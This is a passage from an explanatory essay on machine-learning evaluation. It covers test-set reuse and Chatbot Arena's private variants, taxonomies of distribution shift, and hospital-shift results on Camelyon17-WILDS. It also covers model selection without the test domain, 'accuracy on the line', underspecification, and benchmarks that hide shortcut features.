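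The exceptions had unusual test sets. One had brain recordings from only seven people, and another had only 90 items in its public part. On 90 yes-or-no items, the best of 100 people guessing at random would score about 63%. In others, the organisers had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse, and they question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable.

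The data don't fully support that last doubt. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and awards prizes based on the private score, so participants have good reason not to optimize for the public one. The study shows that reuse did little harm under those rules. A researcher who publishes only the score on the reused test set has more incentive to optimize for that score.

Reuse may do so little harm for at least two reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who switch models only after a clear improvement are in effect following the Ladder without being told to. Recht and colleagues add that the models in use may be much alike, and found that networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. The scores of similar models differ less by chance, so picking the best one inflates the result less. If the results of the 100 guessers had a correlation of 0.9 on each question, the best guesser's expected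 score would be 51.3% instead of 54%. Recht and colleagues say that their data hardly favours either explanation.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A more recent dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, where users keep supplying new questions. Each user puts a question to two anonymous language models and votes for the better answer, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each language model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants there and publish only the score they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

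*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the effect of luck. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the error bars overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company benefits from noise when it picks the highest of many scores. The error bars were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. Among 27 identical copies with that standard error, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

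The effect shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as users vote on the released model. A simulation published by Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but the paper gives them as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena fairly objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. The simulation also lets the variants differ in real quality, so part of the gain from releasing the best one reflects a better model.

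LMArena said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes serve as a fresh test set for the chosen model, which is a good remedy for selection by luck. Singh and colleagues want to ban withdrawing scores and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. They also describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies, while LMArena says that the policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone.

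Collecting new votes doesn't correct the score of a model that developers have tuned to the kind of question Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to the live site. If tuning has the same effect there, the higher score is accurate for Arena users but would mislead anyone who uses the model for other kinds of questions.

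In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) asks why benchmarks have led to progress despite their flaws. According to Agenda Bookshop's description, Hardt finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of any one of them. The results on the rebuilt ImageNet fit this finding, since scores fell by more than 11 points while the order of the models stayed almost the same. But Recht and colleagues made the new images as close to the old ones as they could. Rankings can change on other new data, as they did with Søgaard and colleagues' part-of-speech labeller.

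### What secrecy buys

Keeping the test set secret matters most when it is small, when developers make many attempts, or when a high score is worth a lot of money. In those cases, it is sensible to finalize the model before opening the test set, record every evaluation on it, and keep a random part sealed for one final run. A large gap between scores on the sealed part and the rest would suggest reuse, because both come from the same distribution. A test set from a new hospital needs the same protection.

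For a large benchmark with ordinary use, the evidence suggests that collecting new data is more useful than keeping the test set more secret. Reuse typically inflated scores by less than a point on Kaggle, while a barely noticeable difference in how workers had selected the images accounted for about eight points of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet.

A sealed test set or a private language model benchmark gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance on the distribution the data came from. It does not measure performance on any other distribution, such as hospital B's in the scanner mark example.

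## Building a test of distribution shift

To find out how a model trained on images from hospital A will perform at hospital B, an evaluator needs images from B, or from somewhere that differs from A in a similar way. If the evaluator calls this test set "out-of-distribution", readers learn only that it differs from the training data. They also need to know how it differs and whether the developers used it to choose the model.

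### Saying what changed

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize a standard definition under which any difference from the training distribution makes data out-of-distribution (OOD). They warn that people may think they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. The definition covers both very small and very large differences. If half of the patients in the training data are ill, test data in which 49% are ill is OOD, and so is a set of unrelated photographs.

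They separate four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For a model trained on hospital A's chest X-rays, a natural reading of the names gives these examples:

- **Transformed:** A's own images after someone has blurred them.
- **Related:** chest X-rays from hospital B.
- **Complement:** images of things the training data doesn't cover, such as knees or cats.
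- **Synthetic:** artificial X-rays that a computer program generates for the test.

A model can do well on one type of shift and badly on another, so Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they considered. A useful statement includes what changed and what stayed the same, because readers need both to judge whether a result applies to their own case.

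The label "OOD" is especially confusing in research on OOD detection, which often aims to notice inputs from classes the model was never taught. A detector passes if it flags the cat. At hospital B, the classes haven't changed and doctors want correct diagnoses, so a program that flagged every image would be useless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) contrasts this popular detection research with the problem of generalizing to natural shifts.

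How well a detection method works depends on the type of shift. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found little agreement on a formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) text and split it into two kinds. In a background shift, the topic or style changes but the classes stay the same, as when a program that rates film reviews receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, new classes appear. Across 14 pairs of data sets, methods that flag improbable text did better on background shifts, and methods that flag low confidence did better on semantic shifts. A report that one method is "better at detecting OOD text" is therefore incomplete unless it states the kind of shift.

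In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wibowo, Santos and colleagues make a similar complaint about the OOD label when it is applied to programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. The label doesn't specify which part of the interaction changed, and they list five parts that can. For a robot, these might be its starting position, what its camera shows, how its motors carry out commands, how the floor responds, and how the trainer scores the result. None of the studies they selected tested a change in what the program observes or in how its actions are carried out. In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, no method was best under every kind of change, so they want researchers who claim robustness to name the changes they tested.

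### Five hospitals in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten data sets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new countries or later years. The full design has five parts: a training set, validation and test sets from the training distribution, and validation and test sets from shifted distributions. The two shifted sets also differ from each other. For example, in the data set for identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, the shifted validation photographs come from one group of new cameras and the shifted test photographs from another.

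The hospital data set, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of small square patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to predict whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Half the patches in each set are positive, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

| Set | Source | Patches | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
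| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 | – |
| In-distribution validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 | 93.2% |
| OOD validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| OOD test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% |

These data have no in-distribution test set. Koh and colleagues say that in practice nobody would have labels for a random selection of a slide's patches but not the rest.

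The accuracies are averages over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. For a single model with 70.3% accuracy, the usual formula for 85,054 independent patches gives a standard error of 0.16 points, so an evaluator who trained one model and used that formula would be far too confident about how well the training method performs. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs from anyone who submits results on this data set, but more runs don't make up for having only ten slides from one test hospital.

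Results at the two new hospitals also differed by 14.6 points, for at least two reasons. The team deliberately chose the hospital with the most distinctive-looking patches for the test, and it used the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training, which raised the score there. A developer who had tested only on the fourth hospital would have reported a moderate drop and missed the severe one at the test hospital.

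This test covers a fairly narrow range of shifts. The hospital, slides and patients change, as does the way laboratories stain the tissue, which earlier work on similar data identified as the main difference between hospitals. The scanners also vary, though three of the five hospitals share a scanner type and each of the other two uses its own, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026). The country, the task and the share of tumour patches stay the same, so the test provides no evidence about a hospital where only one patch in a thousand contains tumour.

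### Checking that the shift caused the drop

The move to a new hospital may not account for all of the 22.9-point drop in the model's score, from 93.2% to 70.3%, because the two scores come from different patches and the fifth hospital's may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, the heads will be harder to pick out there even for a program trained in that region.

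A fair comparison keeps the test items the same and changes the training data, as Hocking and colleagues did with their "other" and "same" models. The new distribution rarely has enough labelled data to train a comparable model on its own, so WILDS often trains that model on a mixture of old and new data.

For the tumour data, the team moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. This added less than 2% to the training data, but accuracy on the nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The test patches hadn't become any easier, so at least some of the drop came from the shift. The remaining gap of about ten points to the in-distribution score is harder to explain. One slide may be too little to learn from, as Koh and colleagues suggest. The in-distribution score is also inflated, because its patches come from slides used in training, unlike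 the patches from the nine test slides.

Keeping each slide in a single set can make the sets' label proportions very different. *PRISM* (2026), a comparison of eight large tissue-image models on the same data, reports that doing so gave tumour shares between 0.1% and 83%. In one hospital the share was 5.8% in the training set and 81% in the test set, so preventing slide overlap would have introduced a large label shift. The researchers let slides overlap between sets within a hospital and described the in-distribution scores as an upper bound. They also tested every ordered pair of the five hospitals, so their conclusions depend less on the choice of test hospital.

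Comparing scores on different items can also understate the effect of a shift. In another WILDS data set, the task is to identify which genetic treatment a group of cells received, and the shift is to new batches of experiments. Accuracy was 35.9% on held-out images from the training batches and 29.9% on new batches, a drop of 6 points. When the training set included some images from the new batches, accuracy on those batches was 39.8%, so the fair estimate of the drop is 9.9 points. The held-out images from the old batches had included slightly more of a cell type that was difficult for the model.

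Koh and colleagues examined another data set, records of police stops in New York, but left it out of WILDS because distribution shift did not appear to explain the model's uneven performance. The model had to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one, and it did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. But models trained specifically on those groups or locations did no better, so the researchers attributed the gap to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing.

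WILDS also left out data sets where the shift did little harm. For Amazon and Yelp reviews, many of the shifts tested, such as to later years or other product categories, caused only modest drops in performance. WILDS is therefore useful for studying harmful shifts, but it can't show how common they are.

### Later results on the same slides

Others have reproduced the original result. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes training the same type of network from scratch on data from the three training hospitals. The network reached 96.6% on in-distribution validation patches, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. The researchers used only in-distribution data to choose which version of the network to keep, so neither held-out hospital influenced the choice.

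Much larger models, first trained on huge collections of tissue images, seem to have nearly closed the gap. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17*, an automatically compiled leaderboard, lists balanced accuracies from April 2025 of 98.3% for UNI, 97.1% for Virchow and 96.0% for CTransPath. These figures are only a rough guide, because the teams may not all have used the same split and procedure.

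It is also less clear which data are new to these models. The official split keeps the fifth hospital out of the labelled training data, but a network already trained on tens of millions of slide images may have seen similar stains and images from the same scanner. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a network trained on about 40 million such images, and for that reason doesn't present its results as a standard WILDS entry. WILDS has separate leaderboards for models trained from scratch and for models that use outside data. A hospital that wants a good tumour detector will rightly prefer the larger models, but their scores are weaker evidence that a training method can cope with unfamiliar hospitals.

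### Choosing a model without the test hospital

Developers who want a model to work at a new hospital still have to choose its settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing them and introduced the software package DomainBed. A domain here is one source or style of data, such as a hospital or a set of cartoons.

1. **Training-domain validation.** The developers hold back part of the data from each training domain and keep the model that scores best on the held-back parts together.
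2. **Leaving one domain out.** For each setting, they train several models, each without one of the training domains, and score each model on the domain it didn't use. They pick the setting with the best average and train a final model on all the training domains.
3. **Test-domain validation.** They keep the model that scores best on a sample from the test domain.

The first way uses no information about how models perform when the domain changes. The second does, but it requires training more models. With 20 settings and three hospitals, developers must train 60 models before the final one, each on less varied data than the final model. The third way uses labelled data from the domain that is supposed to be unseen, so the result shows how well developers could do if they already had such data.

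DomainBed covered seven data sets and nine training methods, most designed to generalize to new domains. When all the methods were tuned carefully and compared under the same conditions, ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the pooled data, did about as well as the best of them. Some of the gains claimed for specialized methods had probably come from differences in tuning and other experimental conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for generalizing to new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the model.

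Koh and colleagues report that in the DomainBed experiments, selecting models on in-distribution data led to better OOD performance than selecting them on an OOD validation set. In their own experiments, the OOD validation set did as well or better. They suggest this may be because DomainBed has few domains and they differ greatly, so success on one may not predict success on another. Most WILDS datasets have many more domains. In-distribution scores often predict OOD scores, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists Camelyon17 among the cases where the correlation is weaker.

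The WILDS results on those data show that a model's performance at one new hospital can reveal little about its performance at another. WILDS compared ordinary training with three specialized methods. CORAL pushes the network to process images from all hospitals in the same way. IRM penalizes features that would need a different classifier at each hospital. Group DRO focuses on the training hospital with the highest loss.

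| Training method | Fourth hospital, used for tuning | Fifth hospital, used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |

All three specialized methods beat ordinary training at the fourth hospital and lost to it at the fifth. The differences at the fourth are small enough to be chance. But a developer who relied on those results would have picked CORAL or IRM, and CORAL was almost 11 points worse than ordinary training at the fifth.

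An OOD set that developers use for tuning is a validation set for one shift. A good score on it does not guarantee good performance under other shifts. To claim that a model works at new hospitals in general, developers need to test it on data from at least one other hospital, and preferably several, that they did not use in making any choices about the model.

### Fitting the construction of the test

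Developers can also overfit to an OOD test if they know how it was built. VQA-CP, a popular OOD test, contains questions about pictures. Koh and colleagues describe how its makers changed the distribution of answers to each type of question between the training and test sets to catch programs that ignore the picture and give the most common answer.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that most published methods for this test relied on knowing how it was constructed. Many in effect reversed the training frequencies. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the yes-or-no questions in the training set and to 10% of those in the test set. A program can then score 90% on the test questions by always answering "no", without using the pictures, but it would score 10% on new questions like those in the training set.

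Teney and colleagues showed that very simple methods, including one that generated answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question. They also found that researchers were using the test set to choose their models, and were measuring in-distribution performance only after retraining the model on another version of the data with more balanced answers. The two published scores therefore came from different models, and nobody could tell whether a single model was good at both tests.

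Requiring both scores from the same trained model would expose the program that always says "no". Keeping the test items secret would not expose it, because the program uses only the rule the makers followed to arrange the answers. A second shifted test, built by a rule the developers don't know, is better protection.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

Evaluators can check whether a proposed test set differs from the training data without using the model they want to test. They mix equal numbers of items from both, label each item "old" or "new", train a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the labels, and score it on the rest. Researchers call this a classifier two-sample test, and *Detectron Workshop Presentation* lists it among the methods for detecting covariate shift.

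Let P be the distribution of the old inputs and Q that of the new ones, and suppose the classifier answers "new" for every input in some region A. It is right about a share Q(A) of the new items and 1 − P(A) of the old ones, so

accuracy = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A))

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all regions A. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An accuracy of 90% means that Q(A) − P(A) is 0.8 for the classifier's region, so the distance is at least 0.8 and the two distributions are very different.

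An accuracy of 50% means this classifier found no difference. The distributions may be the same, or the classifier may be too simple or have too few examples to detect a difference. With 1,000 scored items, guessing will usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%, so a result in that range could be due to chance. As a control, the evaluator can run the same check on two random halves of the training data, which should give about 50%. Here too, items from one patient should stay on one side of the split.

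Neither result shows by itself how well a model will do on the new data. Take the model that uses only the scanner mark, and suppose that at both hospitals half the patients are ill and half the images have a mark. A classifier given only the marks can't tell the hospitals apart and scores 50%. A classifier given the lungs as well can label an image "A" when the mark agrees with the diagnosis and "B" when it doesn't. It will correctly label 95% of A's images and 50% of B's, or 72.5% overall. By the formula, that corresponds to a difference of 0.45. The mark-reading model's accuracy also falls by 45 points, because it is wrong on exactly the images where the mark and diagnosis disagree.

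If B's images also had a slightly darker border, the classifier could score nearly 100% even though the border would have no effect on the mark-reading model. So a high score is a reason to look at which features the classifier used. If it relied on the border, the evaluator can crop the border out and run the check again.

The check also can't detect a change in how the same inputs are labelled unless the evaluator has newly labelled cases and gives the classifier the labels too.

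### OOD tests within familiar territory

Many researchers skip such checks and assume a test is OOD because it holds out a category that sounds important. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) examined this habit in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They built more than 700 tests in which models had to predict properties of materials whose chemistry or structural symmetry was missing from the training data.

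Even fairly simple models did well on most of these tests. The team compared numerical descriptions of the training and test materials and found that most of the tests contained materials in regions that the training data covered well. A material can contain a new element and still resemble many training materials in the ways that matter for prediction. The tests with poor results mainly contained materials outside the covered regions. On those tests, more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. Averaging over all the tests would therefore lead a researcher to overestimate both how well the models generalize and how much they gain from more data.

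Whether a test is OOD also depends on the model's training data. Researchers created several well-known image tests, such as collections of sketches and paintings, for models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. CLIP later did very well on the same tests, but it was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, where sketches are common, so sketches may not be OOD for it.

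Two studies of CLIP reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images, until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the reduced data did worse on some tests but still did well overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed whole styles, for example by training only on natural photographs, and found that much of CLIP's performance came from training images in the same style as the test images.

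The results are compatible because the two studies removed different images from the training data. Removing the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches, from which a model can still learn how drawings represent things. Removing every sketch takes away that help. The first study is good evidence that CLIP doesn't depend on near copies of the test images. The second is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a model will handle a style that was absent from its training data.

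New labels can mislead, just as new elements can. The larger collection from which ImageNet was drawn has a class called "African bush elephant", which a careless evaluator could count as new even though ImageNet already has "African elephant".

Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to how new a test item is. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example with a periodic function, where the training data covers about 60% of one period. About 56% of the distant test points correspond to points inside the training range, so a program that has learned the period can answer them almost perfectly. A distance-based detector rejected all the distant points. A group of neural networks that hadn't learned the period did equally badly on the distant points that correspond to the training range and those that don't. How new a test item is therefore depends partly on which regularities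 the model has learned, and the classifier check can't detect those.

### How distant the final test should be

A 2026 proposal recommends that, for general tasks, the final test set be as far from the training data as the task allows, whereas a common textbook rule requires both to come from the same distribution. If the task is to describe what a computer program does, for example, developers might train on programs in Python and C++, validate on Lisp, and test only on Java. A model that passed would have shown that it can do more than describe familiar kinds of Python programs. The proposal also calls for keeping several such test sets in reserve and using each one once or close to it.

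The textbook rule that test data must come from the training distribution is too strict in general, since test items from any distribution give an unbiased estimate for that distribution. The rule is right for finding out whether a model has overfitted to its training sample. If a model scores 95% on its Python training programs and 60% on Java, it may have memorized the Python programs or never learned Java's conventions. Only testing it on new Python programs can distinguish these explanations.

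The proposal is strongest when a developer makes a broad claim. Someone who says that a model understands programs in general should expect it to handle a language it wasn't trained on, and a random split of the Python programs can't test that. Success on test data that is very different from the training data is impressive because few shortcuts would work on both.

Failure is harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues required their data sets to offer models some way of learning to cope with the shift, because no model can handle arbitrary changes. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluation has to limit the type and degree of shift, since no model can generalize to data that bears no resemblance to its training data. A model that fails on a language with completely unfamiliar symbols may still be excellent for every language its users write. In the dispute over maps in environmental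 science, tests on distant places also often made a map look worse than it was.

"As far as possible" is also difficult to apply. Java borrows much of its syntax from C++, so it may be closer to the training data than the Lisp programs used for validation. The evaluator would have to measure the distance, because intuition can be unreliable, as the materials tests show. One distant test also covers only one direction of change. Results on the two new hospitals in WILDS differed by almost 15 points, and success on Java doesn't establish success on a language for designing computer chips.

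For most products, the main test data should come from the conditions in which people will use the model, however much those differ from the training conditions. A company that tests a tumour detector on slides from new hospitals should also test it on new slides from the original hospitals, so that it can tell whether poor results come from the change of hospital or from a model that was already poor. Slides from another species would differ more from the training data, but they would be relevant only if the company planned to sell the detector for veterinary use.

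## Interpreting and reporting the two scores

Developers who test a model for distribution shift get two scores, one on new data from the training distribution (hospital A) and one on the shifted data (hospital B). The first takes much less work to get, because they don't have to collect or label any images from hospital B. For some shifts, developers can tell from the hospital A scores which of several models will do best at hospital B, but they can't tell from those scores alone how well any of them will do there.

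### Thousands of models near a line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They scored each model on a held-out test set and on a shifted one, and converted both accuracies to positions on a bell curve, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. When they plotted the converted scores against each other, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts. R² is the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for.

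| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Animal photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

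In the detailed checks on CIFAR-10, different settings, longer training or more training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how such a line can arise. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

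Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a position on the bell curve. The random push does little harm because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

If α/γ is 0.7, as in their simulation, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, one with 90% to 81.5% and one with 80% to 72.2%. The models keep their ranking even though all three lose accuracy. Every model also lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet, although the relationship between original and new accuracy was almost perfectly linear.

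Even the ranking is less certain for similar models. The typical distance from the line is a tenth of the spread in the shifted scores when R² is 0.99, and about a third when it is 0.881. That hardly affects the ranking of models that range from poor to excellent, but two candidates less than a point apart can easily swap ranks.

To predict a score at hospital B, developers would also need the slope of the line, which they can find only by scoring several models on labelled data from B. They could use that data to score their own model instead. The line is more useful for a third hospital, because Miller and colleagues think that if one shift produces a line, similar shifts probably will too.

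But they also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour slides from five hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images, which fits the theory.

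In the theory, the linear relationship between the two scores also depends on the shift being unrelated to the model. It can break down if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Something similar can happen by accident when a model relies on a scanner mark and the next hospital doesn't use one.

### "Training performance" in a summary

In an online discussion, one writer summarised this result by calling "training performance" an excellent guide to performance on a test set, including one that differs noticeably from the training data. A reader pointed out that the plots compare performance on two test sets, and asked for the summary to say "performance on the hold-out data" instead.

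The change of wording matters because training performance can't reveal overfitting. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example always gets 100% on its training data, since each example is its own nearest neighbour. Miller and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, which a large network can memorize. A plot of training accuracy against shifted accuracy could therefore show many models with 100% training accuracy and very different shifted accuracy.

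The writer doubted that the plots would differ much and thought the comparison between held-out and shifted data was the relevant one anyway. The second point is reasonable, but it is also a reason to make the correction, because someone who believed the original summary might skip the held-out test required for that comparison.

### Fifty copies of one network

Even a correctly measured held-out score can fail to separate good models from bad ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the parameters. Accuracy on the standard test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation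 of 2.4 points. If the scores on the pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart.

A copy's standard score did little to predict how it would do on the altered images. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, whose models covered a wide range of accuracies. The copies' standard scores were practically equal, so they couldn't predict differences on the altered images. How much the copies diverged also depended heavily on the shift. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was just 0.2 points.

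D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts are enough to estimate that difference, but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.4 if β = 0.5 and D = 10, and also if β = 1.4 and D = 1. Under the standard equations, about 48% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. Testing on held-out early data would not show which pair of values is right.

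The medical results are mixed. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic retinopathy varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such images, but the extra variation was larger than the small sample would explain (P = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also seemed to vary more within some skin types, but most of that could have been chance. The clearest medical case was a set of 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, which used different but closely related genetic variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants but very differently on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between their performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

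Using the scanner mark at hospital A improves the in-distribution score, so most copies of the model would probably learn to use it and fail at B in the same way. With underspecification, by contrast, some copies fail on shifted data and others don't, and developers who train a single copy can't tell whether theirs will fail. Training several copies and testing each on shifted data shows how much they vary. If the developers then keep the best copy, they need other shifted data to measure its performance.

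### Higher at one hospital, lower at the other

Sometimes a better in-distribution score goes with a worse shifted score. Suppose a model follows the scanner mark for a share w of patients and uses the lungs for the rest, and that the lungs lead it to the right answer 90% of the time at either hospital. The mark is right 95% of the time at A and 50% at B, so

accuracy at A = 0.95w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 + 0.05w

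accuracy at B = 0.50w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.40w

For each point the model gains at A by relying more on the mark, it loses eight points at B. Developers who choose the model with the highest score at A will choose the one that relies most on the mark.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the data set's makers had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of them, longer training went with slightly higher accuracy on the old hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a method that pushes copies to use different features.

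They think earlier studies missed the falling pattern because of how those studies chose their models. When they plotted only the models with ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart, the pattern became a vertical line. They also describe what each shape in such a plot suggests.

| Plot of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and improvements carry over |
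| Vertical line | Underspecification: models do equally well on the old data and differ on the new |
| Horizontal line at low shifted accuracy | The shift is so severe that no model copes |
| No clear pattern | Underspecification, in a task where models also differ on the old data |
| Falling line | Features that help on the old data do harm on the new |

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further data sets. One of the five, a set of bird pictures, is weak evidence about ordinary conditions, because its makers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds. In another, which consists of abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, nobody arranged the shift. The results show that such trade-offs occur in practice, but not how often, because the team picked data sets that researchers already use to study shift. The in-distribution accuracy of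 the ordinary Camelyon17 models also varied little. Developers can guard against the problem by saving versions of the model from several stages of training and comparing them on a shifted validation set.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a straight line can mean the benchmark doesn't test for shortcuts such as the scanner mark, rather than that they are rare. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article by Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the work, gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model learned to detect the tube. The model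 will also do well at a test hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung have tubes, but it will miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on such features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still had the line, so they consider those benchmarks unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. They recommend using benchmarks without the line, and suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

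The missing line is not enough to identify a good benchmark. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Choosing benchmarks only because they lack a line could therefore select those with the worst labels. A benchmark with a line can also be a good test for a hospital where the old associations still hold.

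The two groups use "misspecified" in nearly opposite ways. Teney and colleagues use it for cases where doing well on the training distribution conflicts with doing well on the shifted one, whereas Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified when it contains no such conflict.

### An average over 71,433 X-rays

A benchmark can also contain the conflict and hide it in an average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to say whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the shifted images on which it was as low as possible:

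1. They recorded which models classified which shifted images correctly.
2. They fixed the size of the subset and gave each image a weight between 0 and 1.
3. A program adjusted the weights step by step to lower the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the heavily weighted images.
4. They checked the resulting subset on models that the search had not used.

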